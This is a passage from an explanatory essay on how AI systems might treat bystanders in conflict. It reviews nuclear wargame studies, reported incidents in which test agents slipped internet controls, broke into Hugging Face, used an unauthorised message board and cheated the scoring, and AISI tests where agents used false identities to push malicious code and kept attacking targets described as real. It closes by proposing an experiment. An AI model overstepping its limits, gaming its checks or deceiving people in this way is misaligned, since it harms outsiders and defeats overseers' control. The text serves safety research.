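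The main difference is that the human defenders had some reason to care about the people they harmed. The Nationalists denied responsibility for the flood throughout the war, which suggests they cared what others thought of it. Churchill repeatedly asked how many French people had died. Even The Janit0r claimed to have tried repairing devices before destroying them.

Some of these reasons were selfish, and an indifferent AI could share them while it still needed people. It would not have the others.

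## How do today's AI systems treat bystanders in a contest?

No AI systems have fought a war, so the evidence on how they would treat bystanders is indirect. Researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, but those games have no real victims. In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during security tests, but they were trying to finish a task rather than defeat another AI.

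### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a move and then chose its actual move. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

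The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident or a misunderstood order, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. The models differed in how far they went:

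| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who backed down only a quarter of the time.

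The models also differed in how they reasoned about civilians. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoid population centres. Gemini threatened to launch everything at its rival's population centres unless the rival stopped all operations. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a way to get results, without treating their use as crossing a moral line.

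GPT-5.2's care in choosing targets did not always help. In one game, it chose several small strikes on military targets, which it called "controlled", but the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. An accident had the same result in another game. A fighter that tries to spare civilians can still kill them if it chooses attacks that can easily escalate.

Deadlines made a large difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them every time and won six out of eight. This fits the earlier argument that restraint puts a fighter at a greater disadvantage when time is running out. Payne warns, however, that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. He suspects that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference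 for restraint that enough pressure can overcome, but he can't confirm this without details of how OpenAI trained it.

Rivera and colleagues had earlier found a similar readiness to escalate in several language models in simpler conflicts (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Payne also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

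Framing mattered in Payne's games too. He gave the leaders personalities in his instructions, and in some games he told a model that its opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that instruction, along with its assigned role as the aggressor, when it decided to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. Earlier in the same game it had referred to what "the scenario" stated, so it was evidently treating the situation as one that somebody had written. A model that does this may readily start a nuclear war because it treats the casualties as fictional.

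Payne acknowledges that the states, their capabilities and the conditions for victory were artificial. The models' views may come from Cold War writing on strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The games are also limited as evidence about collateral damage because their civilians belonged to one of the two sides. Gemini threatened cities to coerce their government, which resembles hostage-taking more than harm to people whom neither side cares about.

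### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached other outside systems and that OpenAI had missed several warning signs.

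For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the incident for METR. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats.

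About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An earlier Fortune account (2026) said they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

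In both accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face because it had something they could use. The break-in was therefore deliberate, unlike the collateral damage from a blackout. But the agents' test scores did not depend on any harm to the company. An AI at war might similarly take over a power station for its electricity, without caring what happened to the station's other customers.

Roughly 500 agents stayed out of the attack. At least one judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the others may have been busy with something else. The evidence about motives is weaker than it looks because it comes largely from the agents' own records, and 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to noze.

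OpenAI's agents found and attacked an outsider, Hugging Face, without anyone at the company choosing it as a target. The worms that fought one another in 2003, by contrast, spread as their creators had programmed them to.

### AISI's tests on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated company network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

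In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agents were trying to complete the challenge, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the permitted limits, so leaving outsiders alone would have meant giving up on the task. That belief can't fully explain why agents broke the limits, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

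The limits were not entirely clear. OpenAI reports that the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain which uses of the internet were allowed. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the tests do not show what the public versions of these models would do.

Some of the targets were chosen through mistaken identity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that mistook two unconnected software developers for part of the challenge because of coincidental matches in what it found online. It had already reasoned that GitHub, the site where they worked, was probably real. If AI systems at war hid on other people's computers, such coincidences could make a hospital or a bank look like part of the enemy.

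### Telling the agent that the target is real

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known it was attacking a real outsider. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations where the agent received a summary of what it had done so far, then either continued with the task or answered questions about whether continuing would do harm. The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited this summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked as often as before.

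An indifferent AI would behave this way whether or not it believed the victim was real. But the model may not have believed the new information. Its written reasoning often claimed that the target was simulated, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues found invalid. It never made the opposite mistake of wrongly arguing that a target was real.

These excuses are some evidence against complete indifference, since an indifferent agent would not need to convince itself that nobody will get hurt. Perhaps harm to real people counted for something in the model's reasoning, but too little to change what it did. The excuses could also be a verbal habit it learned from people, with little influence on its choices. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

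Other models showed similar problems, though often to a lesser degree. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. The replays began with much of the work already done, so the 83 per cent figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would attack when starting the task from the beginning. The gap between the models is more informative because they all started from similar conditions.

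XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour might not carry over to a real conflict.

Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests by another evaluation company. These are weaker evidence about bystanders, because the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Such incidents seem rare. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no further cases as serious.

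### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations of GPT-6 Astra from before its public release, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope. OpenAI had meanwhile built its own test from what it learned in the Hugging Face incident. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the permitted targets. The two tests ranked the models in opposite orders:

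| Model | Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | Went beyond permitted targets in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model based on results like the one in the last column. The results may differ because OpenAI knew about this kind of failure and trained Astra to avoid it, while AISI's simulation was different enough for the problem to reappear. Astra may also have attacked AISI's targets because it detected that they were simulated. AISI considers this possibility the main limitation of its results, but thinks the model could behave the same way outside a simulation. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often Astra would harm outsiders in ordinary use, let alone in a war.

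AISI also rewrote the instructions to put only the listed local systems in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and was automatically told to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking suggests some regard for the operator's wishes, but an AI could obey its operator faithfully and still give no weight to anyone else.

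These agents are also getting better at breaking into protected networks. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. The results suggest that an agent that ignored its limits could reach more outsiders. They do not show how the models would do against an opponent, because no human or AI defender responded to the attack.

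### An experiment with a price for sparing people

None of these studies measures how much an AI would give up to spare bystanders while fighting another AI. A direct test would need AIs on both sides, bystanders whose fate doesn't itself affect the score, and a known disadvantage to sparing them.

Suppose two agents compete for a simulated power network, and each is scored on its chance of ending up in control of it. The network also supplies a town. The agents are told about the town and its population but are not told to protect it. Each agent can attack its opponent's machines directly or cut a shared power line, which also stops the town's water pumps.

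The researchers would first measure how much sparing the town reduces an agent's chance of winning. They could run 1,000 games in which the agent is never allowed to cut the line and another 1,000 in which it always cuts it, against the same opponent. If it wins 52 per cent of the first set and 57 per cent of the second, sparing the town lowers its win rate by five percentage points. The researchers could make this difference larger or smaller by changing how well the machines are protected.

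The agents would then choose for themselves. If sparing the town loses no points, an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either method, so an agent that nearly always leaves the line alone probably isn't indifferent. If sparing the town loses five points, an indifferent agent that judges the odds correctly will cut the line. If an agent cuts it only when sparing the town would lose more than ten points, those ten points roughly measure how much the town matters to it. The researchers could repeat the games with towns of different sizes. An agent that gives up ten points for a thousand people and no more than ten for a million is probably following a rule against harming towns rather than weighing lives.

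An agent might also leave the line alone for reasons unrelated to people, such as a habit of avoiding large attacks. In a second version of the game, the line would supply empty warehouses instead of a town. Only a difference between the two versions would show that the people affected the agent's choice. Detecting that difference would take many games. If agents spare the town about half the time, the difference between the versions has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 100 games of each, so a real difference of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 400 games of each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points.

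The researchers should also ask each agent to estimate its odds of success with each method. An agent that overrates the direct attack may spare the town by mistake, as the defender did in the earlier example. Some games should have a deadline, because GPT-5.2's behavior changed so much under one, and some should have an opponent that cuts the line first.

The hardest thing to find out would be what an agent would do if it thought the town was real, because no researcher could put an actual town at risk. Researchers could vary what the agent is told about whether the people are real, as AISI did, but Mythos 5 kept attacking after being told that its target was real, and its stated reasons did not reliably explain why.

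Commercial models are also trained to avoid harm, so their results wouldn't show how an AI trained only to win would behave. The researchers could train a copy of one model on the score alone and have both versions play the same games. If the original gave up ten points to spare the town and the copy gave up none, training to win would have been enough to remove the restraint.
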